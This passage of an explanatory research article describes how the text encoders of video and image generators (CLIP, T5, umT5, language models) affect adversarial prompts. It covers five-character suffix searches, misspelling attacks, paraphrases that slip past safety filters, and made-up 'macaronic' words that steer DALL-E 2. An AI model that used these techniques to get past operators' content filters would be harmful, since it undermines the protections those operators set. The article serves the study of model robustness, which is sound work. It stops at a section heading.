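# How the text encoder of a video generation model affects which adversarial prompts work and transfer

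## How a prompt reaches a video model, and where an attack can act

A text-to-video model turns a written description, the prompt, into a short clip. Most of these models have three main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), a denoiser uses those vectors to turn random noise into a compressed video, and a decoder expands the compressed video into frames. Developers train the denoiser but tend to reuse an existing text encoder. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that they often freeze the encoder to save memory and computation. Two otherwise very different video models can therefore contain the same encoder with identical weights.

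An adversarial prompt is designed to make a model fail, for instance by producing a clip that ignores the request or shows content the operator has tried to block. Some people write such prompts by hand, and others find them by automatic search. The search that takes the least compute runs on the text encoder alone. Whether a prompt found this way also works on other video models may depend on which encoder those models use.

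### From words to frames

An example of a harmless prompt is "The camera follows a motor-boat chasing dolphins in the sea," from *Wan* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's open video model Wan.

The tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each with its number in the list. A common word like "camera" usually has its own entry, while "motor-boat" is probably split into several tokens. A typing error can split any word in the same way, which attacks that add or swap characters exploit. If two letters in "camera" are swapped, the word no longer matches its entry, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments that may have nothing to do with cameras.

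The text encoder then computes one vector for each token, taking other tokens of the sentence into account. The list of vectors is called the embedding, and in Wan it can hold vectors for up to 512 tokens. The length of each vector depends on the encoder. *oboro* (Mizutani, Matano and colleagues, 2025), a report on a Japanese image model, gives a length of 768 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 2022 image generator from which several early video models descend.

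The denoiser's training shows exactly where the prompt enters. Wan's developers take a real video in compressed form, x₁, and a sample of random noise, x₀, and mix them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The network u receives the mixture xₜ, the embedding c of the video's caption and the number t, and predicts the direction from the noise to the video, x₁ − x₀. Training minimises the squared error ‖u(xₜ, c, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖². To generate a clip, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. The prompt affects this process only through c, so two prompts with the same embedding would yield the same clip from the same noise, however different their wording.

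Wan's denoiser takes in c through cross-attention. Compression reduces a typical clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels to a grid of 21 × 45 × 80 patches, 75,600 in all. Each layer computes a query vector q for every patch, and a key k and a value for every token of the prompt. The patch receives an average of the values weighted by softmax(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in q and in k, so a token counts for more the better its key matches the query. Patches where the boat is taking shape can draw mostly on the vectors for "motor-boat". *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mechanism in ModelScope, an open video model that Alibaba released in 2023.

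Other denoisers use joint attention, in which text tokens and image patches form a single sequence and influence each other in both directions. Mizutani and colleagues describe this for the image model Lumina-Image 2.0. The text vectors change as they mix with the picture, whereas cross-attention gives every layer the same fixed embedding. This could matter for attacks because the denoiser has more opportunity to change the meaning of the encoder's output.

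After the last denoising step, the video decoder expands the compressed result into frames. Wan's decoder receives no text, so a prompt can affect the frames only through the denoiser's output.

Operators often add two more components around this core. One is a safety filter, which can check the prompt before it reaches the encoder or check the frames after the decoder. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025), a study of adversarial prompts for video models, says that MMA-Diffusion, an attack on image generators, aims to get past both kinds of filter. A text filter usually has its own word list or classifier, separate from the text encoder. An attacker can therefore exploit any prompt that passes the filter but that the encoder still turns into vectors that steer the denoiser towards the blocked content.

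The other component is a prompt rewriter, a language model that rewords the prompt before it reaches the tokenizer. Wan's developers added one because users' prompts are far shorter than the captions in the training data. They instruct their rewriter, Qwen2.5-Plus, to add detail without changing the meaning, give the subjects natural motion, and arrange the text like a training caption. In English translation from the Chinese, the ten-word prompt about the motor-boat becomes about a hundred words, with a driver in a life jacket, a bright blue sky and a medium tracking shot added. This step matters for attacks because a string of odd characters tuned to one encoder may not survive the rewording, while the meaning of a fluent sentence should survive.

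Some users run a model without the rewriter. LTX lets users of its open model LTX-2.5 turn the rewriter off to keep their exact wording, according to its documentation. MiniMax published the weights of its H3 model in August 2026 but held back the module that translates prompts into a structured intermediate format, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. The encoder may therefore receive quite different text for the same prompt when a researcher tests the downloaded weights than when a user goes through MiniMax's own service.

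### What each kind of encoder has learned

Text encoders fall into families by training task, and that task determines which differences between sentences show up in the embedding.

CLIP was trained contrastively on 400 million pairs of images and captions. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between each caption and its own image and lowers it for the N² − N wrong combinations. This rewards features that distinguish one caption from another, mostly objects, places and styles, but gives little reward for word order. A batch hardly ever contains both a boat chasing dolphins and dolphins chasing a boat, so CLIP can match either picture to its caption from "boat" and "dolphins" alone and has little need to give the two captions different embeddings. Li and colleagues count 49,408 entries in CLIP's tokenizer. The encoder takes at most 77 tokens, too few for Wan's hundred-word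 version of the motor-boat prompt.

T5, a Google model, was trained only on text. It learned to fill in stretches of text removed from web pages, which requires grammar and context because the right words depend on who does what to whom. Because the training included no images, the denoiser has to learn the whole connection between T5's vectors and visible things. T5's vocabulary of 32,000 entries is smaller than CLIP's, but its network is much larger. The encoder of T5-XXL, the version common in image and video generation, has about 4.7 billion parameters, compared with 354 million for CLIP ViT-H/14, one of the bigger CLIP text encoders.

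Wan uses a 5.3-billion-parameter version of umT5, a multilingual variant of T5. Wan's developers wanted users to be able to write prompts in Chinese or English, and wanted the model to render written text in both languages. A multilingual encoder also gives an attacker more options, because a filter built for English may let through a word in another language that umT5 encodes well.

Language-model encoders are the newest family. A large language model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. To use one as an encoder, developers run the prompt through it and take its internal states, one vector per token, as the embedding. Vocabularies tend to be large (128,000 entries for the Llama 3 version that Li and colleagues list). Training on huge amounts of text favors learning almost anything that helps predict how a passage continues, including facts about the world and things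 a writer implies without stating. One drawback is that each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the vector for "motor-boat" contains no information about the dolphins later in the sentence. T5 and umT5 avoid this because they use context from both before and after each token.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these differences in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 image generators with 12 different encoders and kept everything else the same: the denoiser design of Stable Diffusion 2, 46 million image-text pairs and 800,000 training steps. Each generator then produced images for 1,600 test prompts, and GPT-4o scored how well the images matched the prompts, from 0 to 1. Chance variation in the scores was at most about 0.003 in either direction.

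| Encoder | Average | Scene | Comparison | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.522 | 0.480 |
| T5-XXL | 0.741 | 0.809 | 0.717 | 0.599 |
| Mistral-7B, last layer | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.556 | 0.524 |
| Mistral-7B, average of all layers | 0.769 | 0.837 | 0.716 | 0.630 |

CLIP comes closest to T5 on scenes, where having the right nouns helps a lot, and falls further behind on prompts that compare things ("the largest tomato") or deny them ("without any clothes", said of a small dog). This fits the account of the training tasks above but doesn't prove it, because CLIP is also less than a tenth of T5's size and has a 77-token limit, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

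The two rows for Mistral-7B, a language model, make it harder to rank the encoders simply, because an encoder's strength depends partly on how developers extract the embedding from it. Mistral does clearly worse than T5 when the embedding is taken from its last layer, but better than T5 on most skills when the embedding is a normalised average over all layers.

Wan's developers compared umT5 with two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B, by training small versions of their model on an image task. umT5 reached the lowest training loss, even after they gave the language models an extra layer that lets information flow in both directions. They also tested Qwen-VL-7B, a larger network than umT5 that also reads images, and it performed about as well. On FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, umT5 scored 43.01, while Qwen-VL scored 42.91 using its second-to-last layer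 and 43.72 using its last. The developers kept umT5, citing its command of Chinese and English, better composition than language models that read in one direction only, and faster convergence in training. Tencent's developers instead chose a multimodal language model for *HunyuanVideo* (2024). Neither choice is evidence about resistance to attack, which Wan's comparison did not consider.

### Which video models share an encoder

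The first open video models were adapted from image generators and kept their CLIP text encoders. LaVie uses the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Tan, 2025) bases its whole method on this shared encoder. AnimateDiff inserts motion layers into Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it has the same encoder too.

ModelScope builds on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and uses the CLIP ViT-H/14 text encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L/14. The two encoders are easy to confuse because both are called CLIP and take 77 tokens, but they have different weights. Using a prompt optimized on one against the other is therefore a transfer attack, as it would be with any two different encoders.

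CogVideoX and Open-Sora moved to T5, and Wan to umT5. Some later models kept these encoders. *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article on Wan 2.2, lists umT5, and the files of *Linum v2* (2026) contain T5-XXL. Most of the new 2026 releases listed below use language models instead. The files of Lightricks' *LTX-2*, released in January, point to Google's Gemma 3, and its successor, *LTX 2.5*, uses a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3*, MiniMax H3 uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, so its text encoder is about as large as its 33-billion-parameter denoiser. *OmniVAE Release Assets* include a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base.

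| Video model | Text encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | CLIP ViT-L/14, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Mizutani and colleagues, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| LaVie | CLIP, the same as Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Liu and Tan |
| ModelScope | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Wang and colleagues (ModelScope report) |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | T5 | Li and colleagues |
| CogVideoX-2b | T5 | Li and colleagues |
| Open-Sora-Plan | mT5-XXL, an earlier multilingual T5 | *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* |
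| Wan | umT5 | *Wan* |
| Wan 2.2 | umT5 | *Mixture of Video Experts* |
| HunyuanVideo | multimodal language model, plus a summary vector from CLIP-Large | *HunyuanVideo* |
| LTX-2 (2026) | Gemma 3 | Lightricks |
| Linum v2 (2026) | T5-XXL | *Linum v2* |
| LTX-2.5 (2026) | Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | Lightricks |
| MiniMax H3 (2026) | Qwen3-VL-32B | ComfyUI Wiki |
| OmniVAE (2026) | Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, frozen | *OmniVAE Release Assets* |

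An encoder in the middle column may have different weights from the public model it is named after. When makisekurisu-jp opened a thread titled *Is the Gemma4‑12B text encoder just the standard model*, LTX-2.5's developers replied that they had fine-tuned the encoder themselves and that a standard Gemma could not replace it. An attacker who optimizes prompts on the public Gemma 4 is therefore using a related model rather than LTX-2.5's own encoder. But OmniVAE uses its small Qwen model as published, so an attacker can use the public weights to optimize prompts on its exact encoder.

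Closed services such as ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 don't release their text encoders, so outsiders must either search for adversarial prompts on a substitute encoder or send whole prompts to the service. Some companies publish a model's architecture but not its weights, as Meta did in 2024 for Movie Gen, which combines the encoders MetaCLIP, UL2 and ByT5. ByT5 reads text character by character.

### Kinds of attack, and what counts as success

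Attacks on prompts differ in how the result looks and in how the attacker finds it, and papers use both as labels.

A token-level attack inserts or swaps characters, word pieces or nonsense words, which often leaves the prompt looking damaged. A paraphrase attack uses fluent language that implies the unwanted content without naming it. If an operator blocks requests for the Eiffel Tower, inserting stray characters in the middle of the name would be a token-level attack, and asking for "the iron lattice tower that visitors to Paris climb for the view" would be a paraphrase attack.

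The term "embedding-space attack" describes how the attacker searches for a prompt p′. Without running the denoiser, the attacker either moves the embedding E(p′) away from that of the original prompt p, by minimizing the cosine similarity cos(E(p′), E(p)), or moves it towards a chosen target e, by maximizing cos(E(p′), e). The search usually produces token-level changes, because single characters and tokens are easy for a program to vary, but it could also choose among paraphrases.

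Running a text encoder takes trivial computation compared with generating a video. In their insertion attack, Li and colleagues judge each candidate by the finished video, which takes 64 full generations for one prompt. They keep this practical by using two-second clips at low resolution. *Linum v2* reports that five seconds of 720p video takes about 15 minutes to generate on an H100. At that speed, the same search would take 16 hours. But an attacker who uses only the encoder is optimizing a stand-in for the video, and the video itself may not change as intended.

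A prompt transfers when it works on a model other than the one the attacker optimized it against. Transfer matters most for closed services, where it may be the only way to use an embedding-space attack.

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that yield the content the attacker wanted, as judged by a stated detector. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the detector, because a lenient one also counts videos that only come close to that content. It also depends on how many clips the attacker may generate per prompt, because the starting noise is random and a prompt that fails once may succeed on a later try. Some studies report no success rate. Li and colleagues instead measure how much an attack reduces either the video's similarity to the original prompt or the amount of motion in the clip. A 20-point drop in either score is not comparable with a 20% success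 rate.

Papers in this field also tend to conflate three aims that require different things from the encoder. The Eiffel Tower can serve as an example for all three.

- **Degrading a video.** A user asks for a butterfly on the Eiffel Tower, and a small change to the prompt makes the butterfly or the tower disappear. Any wrong video will do, so the embedding may move in any direction as long as the video changes. Li and colleagues study this aim and keep it apart from attacks on safety filters.
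- **Restoring an erased concept.** Developers have altered the model so that it no longer generates the tower (concept erasure), and the attacker wants it back. Now the direction matters. The prompt has to produce vectors from which the altered model still draws a tower, and whether such vectors exist depends on what the developers changed.
- **Passing a filter.** The model can draw the tower perfectly well, but a filter rejects prompts that mention it. The attacker needs a prompt that means "Eiffel Tower" to the encoder and nothing objectionable to the filter. If a second filter checks the frames, the clip has to get past that too.

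Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others. If a few stray characters can distort an encoder's embedding, an attacker can easily degrade the video, but the same fragility may make it harder to produce a specific embedding.

### Two hypotheses about the encoder

The shared-encoder hypothesis is that an attack transfers between models with the same text encoder but mostly fails to transfer between models with different ones. The rationale is that if two models use the same frozen encoder, an adversarial prompt produces exactly the same embedding in both, and each denoiser receives the prompt only through that embedding.

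Liu and Tan's work on defense provides some support. They altered the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using four generated images per concept, until the image model stopped generating the concept. They then put the altered encoder into LaVie without changing LaVie's denoiser. In their examples, Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower disappeared from the videos too. But they changed the encoder's weights, whereas an attacker can change only its input, and they show sample clips without reporting a success rate.

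The hypothesis is weakest at the denoiser. Two denoisers that receive the same vectors have learned to use them from different data, and a video model may have lost, or never learned, a quirk that made the attack work on images. Li and colleagues go further and argue that the distance an embedding moves is almost useless for predicting how much the video degrades. If this holds in general, an attack can transfer perfectly at the embedding level and still have no effect on the video.

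Transfer to a model with a different encoder would also not always refute the hypothesis. A fluent paraphrase may work on every model because every competent encoder extracts the same meaning from it. Prompts that make no sense to a human reader are the informative ones, because there is no obvious reason why two encoders with different vocabularies and training would extract the same meaning from them.

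According to the trade-off hypothesis, better language understanding makes a model less vulnerable to odd tokens but more vulnerable to implied meaning. An encoder that has learned how the words in a sentence relate can use the intact words around a damaged one to compensate for the damage, and may give little weight to a meaningless string at the end of a prompt. The same ability lets it connect "the iron lattice tower that visitors to Paris climb" with the Eiffel Tower, where a weaker encoder might represent only a generic tower. On this view, CLIP models should be most vulnerable to token-level attacks and models with language-model encoders to paraphrases, with T5 and umT5 somewhere in between.

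That ordering is uncertain, because Mistral-7B ranks above or below T5 depending on which layers the developers use. Released models are also poorly suited to testing the encoder's effect, because those with language-model encoders tend to be newer, with larger denoisers and more training data, and several include a prompt rewriter. If a nonsense string fails against such a model, the rewriter may have deleted it before it reached the encoder. If a paraphrase works, the reason may be that the denoiser can draw what older encoders already understood. To isolate the encoder, someone would have to swap it while holding the rest constant, as Wang and colleagues did for image generators, and then attack the resulting models. Their study measured only how well the generators followed ordinary prompts.

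## Five added characters against Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder

Embedding-space attacks on diffusion models go back to March 2023, when Zhuang, Zhang and Liu published *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*. They reported that adding five characters to a prompt could substantially change the content of Stable Diffusion's images. The attack is "query-free" because the search uses only the CLIP text encoder and generates no images. Later work on video models borrowed the method and the idea that the weakness lies in the encoder.

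### The objective

The attacker leaves the prompt p as it is and looks for a five-character suffix s that turns the embedding as far as possible from its original direction:

minimize over s: cos(E(p), E(p + s)), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. All the user's words stay in place, so a person reading the changed prompt would still expect the same picture.

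Stable Diffusion's embedding has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers when joined end to end. To show the calculation with just four made-up numbers, suppose the encoder turns "a red kite over a beach" into (2, 1, 2, 4), and the attacker is comparing two suffixes, A and B.

| Prompt | Made-up embedding | Cosine, all four numbers | Cosine, first two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 2, 4) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
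| With suffix A | (1, 2, 2, 4) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| With suffix B | (2, 1, 4, −2) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Each of the three vectors has length √25 = 5. For suffix A, the sum of products is 2·1 + 1·2 + 2·2 + 4·4 = 24, so the cosine is 24/(5·5) = 0.96. For suffix B, the sum is 2·2 + 1·1 + 2·4 + 4·(−2) = 5, so the cosine is 5/25 = 0.20. The attacker keeps B because its cosine is lower. This calculation uses no images, so the attacker assumes that the suffix with the lower cosine also does more damage to the image.

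### Three ways to search, and a way to aim

With 95 characters to choose from, there are about 7.7 billion possible five-character suffixes. That is too many to try them all, so Zhuang, Zhang and Liu used three shortcuts.

Greedy search tries every character in the first position, keeps the one with the lowest cosine similarity, and then does the same for each remaining position. With five positions and 95 possible characters, this takes 5 × 95 = 475 runs of the encoder. The search can miss pairs of characters that have little effect separately but a large effect together.

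A genetic algorithm keeps a population of suffixes. In each round it discards those with the highest cosines, recombines the rest and changes a few characters at random. It takes more runs than greedy search but tries combinations that greedy search never reaches.

Projected gradient descent uses the gradient of the cosine similarity to find which small change to the encoder's input would lower the similarity fastest. Characters can't be changed by small amounts, so the attack usually gives each candidate character at each position an adjustable weight. It updates the weights using the gradient, moves them back into the permitted range (the projection), and finally picks the candidate with the most weight at each position. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters for this, whereas greedy and genetic search need only its output.

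All three make the image wrong without controlling how. The targeted variant is meant to remove one object and leave the rest of the image unchanged. It first looks for the embedding entries linked to the object, which Zhuang, Zhang and Liu call steerable key dimensions. For a kite, one can compare pairs of sentences that differ only in the kite, such as "a dog on a lawn and a kite" and "a dog on a lawn". An entry that moves in the same direction in nearly every pair is probably related to kites. The search then minimizes the cosine over those entries only.

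If the first two numbers in the example are the kite entries, the targeted attack chooses suffix A instead of B. Suffix B leaves those entries unchanged (cosine 1.00), while A lowers their cosine to 4/5 = 0.80 and leaves the other two numbers, which might stand for the beach, unchanged. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu reported that the targeted attack removed the chosen content without changing the rest much. This works only to the extent that the encoder keeps objects in separate entries. If kites and beaches shared most of their entries, removing one would damage the other.

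### Why the encoder is enough, and what that predicts

Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 4*, a copy of the model's documentation, describes the text encoder as a fixed, pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14, which anyone can download. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as drawing an image from a probability distribution G(v), where v is the prompt's embedding. An attacker who has the encoder can compute the exact v that the generator G will receive without knowing anything about G.

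The shared-encoder hypothesis predicts that a suffix found this way also works on other generators with the same frozen encoder. For CLIP ViT-L/14, these would include Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the video models LaVie and AnimateDiff. The prediction fails if the developers have fine-tuned the encoder or take the embedding from a different layer. Retraining CLIP to be more robust could likewise protect many generators at once, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) is one attempt to do this.

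A result from Yang and colleagues at first looks like evidence against the prediction. Like Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, they assumed access to CLIP but not to the generator. Their goal was harder because the suffix had to replace the object in the prompt with a specific other object. With four added tokens, they reached success rates above 81.8% on two open image models. Suffixes made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked 50.4% of the time on version 2.1, which has a different CLIP encoder, ViT-H/14.

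Half of the suffixes survived the switch, which suggests that they did not just exploit quirks of one encoder. Yang and colleagues noticed that the suffixes often contained tokens related to the new object, even though they had barred its 20 closest synonyms. A related word means much the same to both encoders, so the 50.4% probably reflects shared meaning to a large extent. It is weak evidence of how a string of five odd characters would transfer.

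### How much the pictures change

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) still cites the five-character result as a sign that text encoders lack robustness, but a larger retest suggests the effect is modest.

In *CAHS-Attack*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran the three searches against Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their short prompts were "A photo of" followed by one of the 1,000 object classes in the ImageNet image collection. ChatGPT-4 wrote a second set of longer, more varied prompts. The researchers generated 50,000 images per evaluation and measured the CLIP score, which is the similarity CLIP computes between the images and the prompt. The last row of the table shows their own attack, which minimizes the same cosine.

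| Search | Short: cosine | Short: CLIP score | Long: cosine | Long: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 0.818 | 0.313 |
| Genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.653 | 0.263 | 0.806 | 0.325 |
| CAHS-Attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

Genetic search, the best of the three on short prompts, lowers the CLIP score by 0.022. Xia and colleagues' own attack lowers it by 0.130, so a much larger drop was possible. On long prompts the three searches still bring the cosine down to about 0.8, but the images match the prompt as well as before, or slightly better with gradient descent. These are averages, so a few images may be badly wrong, but a cosine of 0.8 was clearly not enough to spoil the typical image.

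Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer context of long prompts. CLIP's text encoder may also contribute, because it computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore cannot change the vectors of the words in front of it, and the denoiser still receives an intact vector for "kite". The suffix affects only its own vectors and those of the filler tokens that pad the prompt to 77 tokens. This leaves around 70 positions to distort after a prompt of six or seven tokens, but far fewer after a long prompt.

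CAHS-Attack does much more damage because it changes three characters inside the prompt before adding three at the end. When Xia and colleagues ran the two stages separately, the suffix stage alone gave CLIP scores of 0.259 on short prompts and 0.323 on long ones, about the same as the 2023 attack. Changing characters inside the prompt gave 0.163 and 0.256 without any suffix. Nearly all the damage to the CLIP score thus comes from misspelling the user's words. In "A photo of" plus a class name, the name is the only word that describes the subject, and changing three characters can make it unrecognizable. This is a weaker finding than the original one, that adding irrelevant characters after a readable prompt could change the image.

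Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's fragility comes from its CLIP encoder. But they tested only one generator and one encoder, so their results cannot show how much of the damage comes from the encoder and how much from the denoiser.

Yang and colleagues suggest why the cosine similarity between text embeddings is a poor predictor of the image. They filled 100 sentence templates with four subjects (cat, dog, bird and person) and compared the embeddings of the 400 prompts with those of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. The image embeddings clustered by subject, but the text embeddings didn't. Sentences built on the same template could lie close together even when one was about a cat and the other about a bird. A good part of the distance between two text embeddings therefore reflects how the sentences are built. A search that only maximizes distance can use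 its five characters to increase that part and still leave the cat in the image.

Li and colleagues aimed the five-character attack at the encoders of four video models and lowered the match between video and prompt by at most 3.3 points out of 100, which further complicates the prediction.

### Does the damage arise in the encoder?

Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this within months of the original attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) uses mistakes that people really make: typing errors, look-alike characters such as a zero for an "o", and spellings that sound the same. The search ranks the words in a prompt by how much removing each one changes the images. It then tries five random misspellings of the most important word, keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word.

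To locate the damage, Gao and colleagues ran this search on Stable Diffusion with three kinds of goal:

- **CLIP alone.** Make the embedding of the misspelled prompt as different as possible from the original's, as in the 2023 attack.
- **The diffusion process alone.** Make the images match the original prompt as badly as possible while keeping the two text embeddings similar.
- **Both.** Make the images differ as much as possible from the original ones, with no condition on the embeddings.

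They used 50 prompts written by ChatGPT and 50 captions from a photo collection, and misspelled between 0 and 80% of the words. At each level they measured how similar the changed prompt was to the original, and how well 15 images made from the changed prompt matched the original. The slope of the line plotting the second score against the first is the number of points of image match lost for each point of text similarity lost.

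For typing errors in the ChatGPT prompts, the slope was 0.21 when the search attacked CLIP alone and 0.46 when it attacked the diffusion process alone. A 10-point drop in text similarity went with a loss of about 2 points of image match for the first attack and nearly 5 for the second. Attacks on both had slopes in between. Gao and colleagues conclude that attacking the diffusion process harms the image more for the same change in the text.

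The paper reports these figures inconsistently. It describes the slope for the attack on CLIP as the steepest in one sentence and the lowest in the next. It also gives the largest gap between slopes as 0.15, although 0.46 and 0.21 differ by 0.25. The conclusion agrees with the two quoted slopes, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

The slopes also partly reflect how the searches were set up. A search required to keep the text embeddings similar will find prompts whose embeddings have moved little, and that alone makes its line steeper. Every misspelling reaches the denoiser through the encoder, so "attacking the diffusion process" has to mean finding changes that look small by CLIP's similarity score but that the denoiser reacts to strongly. Such changes can exist because the score compares one summary vector per prompt, while Stable Diffusion's denoiser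 uses the vectors of all the tokens. The vector for "kite" can therefore change a lot while the summary vector barely changes.

On this reading, the attack still works through the encoder, as Zhuang, Zhang and Liu said, but which shifts matter depends on the denoiser. That weakens the prediction about transfer, because two denoisers may be sensitive to different shifts.

Using the generated images to guide the search seems to work, but it takes a lot of computation. In Gao and colleagues' main test, about three typing errors per prompt lowered the image match on the ChatGPT prompts from 27.6 to 23.2 on a 100-point scale, and three human judges put the success rate at 84% on average. The attack needed about 19 rounds of image generation per prompt, and the whole study took roughly 250 days of GPU time. The search seems necessary, because many prompts still gave correct images when the researchers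 misspelled the important words by hand.

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, also from 2023, likewise optimizes through the generated images and adds words to the prompt without changing the subject's name. It reports that the attack kept the subject out of the image for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones. Xia and colleagues also retested this attack and found that the CLIP score fell from 0.279 to 0.269 on short prompts and rose from 0.318 to 0.331 on long ones. The two studies measure different things, but such a high success rate is hard to reconcile with images that match the prompt about as well as before.

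## Nonsense words that image generators understand

Stray characters can push an image away from what the user asked for, but some meaningless strings make a generator draw one particular thing. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) describes several that worked on OpenAI's DALL-E 2, an image generator that uses CLIP embeddings.

Daras and Dimakis asked DALL-E 2 for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." The model was bad at drawing text, so the subtitles came out as gibberish. When they used the gibberish as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. The bird string also worked inside a longer prompt, where asking for a cartoon version produced cartoon birds. They suggested that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary that appeared in its pictures and worked in its prompts.

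They reported no success rates beyond a few examples, but they did describe failures. A longer string for "bugs" produced bugs in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird string produced flying insects in some styles.

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried to repeat another of their examples, in which two whales talk about food and their subtitles produce seafood when used as a prompt. According to IFLScience's *Text to Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language Researcher Claims*, the subtitles in Hilton's image read "Evve waeles", which he took for nonsense or a garbled "whales". He thought the original result was luck. He also found that adding "3D render" to some of the strings changed what they produced, but conceded that the bird string gave birds every time. Bach (2022), another critic, agreed that the bird string was no hoax but called its connection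 to the drawn subtitles spurious, because the model writes different "secret words" each time.

The critics therefore made a good case against a hidden language, but not against the narrower claim that some meaningless strings reliably steer the model, which is the only claim that matters for attacks.

### Words built from pieces of other words

Reading subtitles is a poor way to find such strings, since most strings found this way do nothing. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) instead built them by joining fragments of words from several languages. He combined the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds" (Vögel, uccelli, oiseaux, pájaros) into "uccoisegeljaros", which made DALL-E 2 draw birds. He called this macaronic prompting, after an old term for texts that mix languages. The method also worked for butterflies, lizards, rabbits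 and aeroplanes.

Millière also described a looser method, evocative prompting, in which the made-up word only resembles words of a certain kind. Made-up names that looked like Latin species names produced images of animals and plants, and "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village.

He then tried some of the words on DALL-E mini, which despite its name has a different architecture, training set and tokenizer. Several transferred, but others did not. "Farpapmaripterling" gave butterflies in DALL-E 2 and mushrooms in DALL-E mini, while "maripofarterling", made of much the same fragments, gave butterflies in both. "Voiscellpajaraux" gave birds in DALL-E 2 and houses in DALL-E mini. Millière guessed that DALL-E mini had responded to the French look of the whole word instead of the bird fragments inside it. He showed sample images without counting successes, so the experiment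 doesn't show what share of such words transfers.

### From letters to a picture

The tokenizer splits a made-up word into pieces from its vocabulary, as it does with a misspelling. Some of those pieces also occur in real words, so an image generator can respond to a made-up word without having a secret language.

CLIP's tokenizer lowercases a word, starts from single letters and joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order, with the most common pairs first. It splits "Apoploe" into "apo", "plo" and "e". Millière pointed out that the first two pieces also begin the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers).

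T5's tokenizer gives every piece on its list a probability and chooses the split with the largest product. Suppose the probabilities are 0.02 for "a", 0.002 for "ap", 0.003 for "op", 0.001 for "pop", 0.004 for "lo" and 0.03 for "e". Two possible splits then compare as follows:

- a + pop + lo + e: 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.004 × 0.03 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹
- ap + op + lo + e: 0.002 × 0.003 × 0.004 × 0.03 = 0.72 × 10⁻⁹

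| Tokenizer | Split of "apoploe" | Pieces shared with bird families |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | apo, plo, e | apo, plo |
| T5's method, with the made-up probabilities | a, pop, lo, e | none |

With its real vocabulary, T5 may split the word in other places. But nothing in its method makes CLIP's splits more likely, and splits inside "apo" and "plo" would lose the link to birds.

Next, the encoder looks up a starting vector for each piece and adjusts it, layer by layer, using the other pieces. In CLIP, the vector for the final "e" can combine information from "apo" and "plo", which come before it. *Follow the Flow* (2025) reports that CLIP and the language model Gemma also gather the meaning of real words in the vector for the last piece, while in T5 the meaning can be in the vector for any piece. If the resulting vectors resemble those that accompanied pictures of birds in training, the denoiser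 draws a bird.

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the embedding of the bird string lies close to that of "bird". A later experiment suggests that a made-up word can work without this closeness. *MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated Millière's method and plotted the embeddings of cat, dog, car and bird prompts next to those of their made-up replacements. The text embeddings were clearly separate, but the images from both kinds of prompt formed tight clusters. By CLIP similarity, the altered dog prompts were closer to safe prompts (0.951) than to the original dog prompts (0.922).

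This fits Yang, Bai and colleagues' earlier finding that distances between CLIP text embeddings partly reflect sentence structure. A made-up word probably only has to match "bird" in the features the denoiser uses, and an overall similarity score can miss that match.

### How often made-up words work

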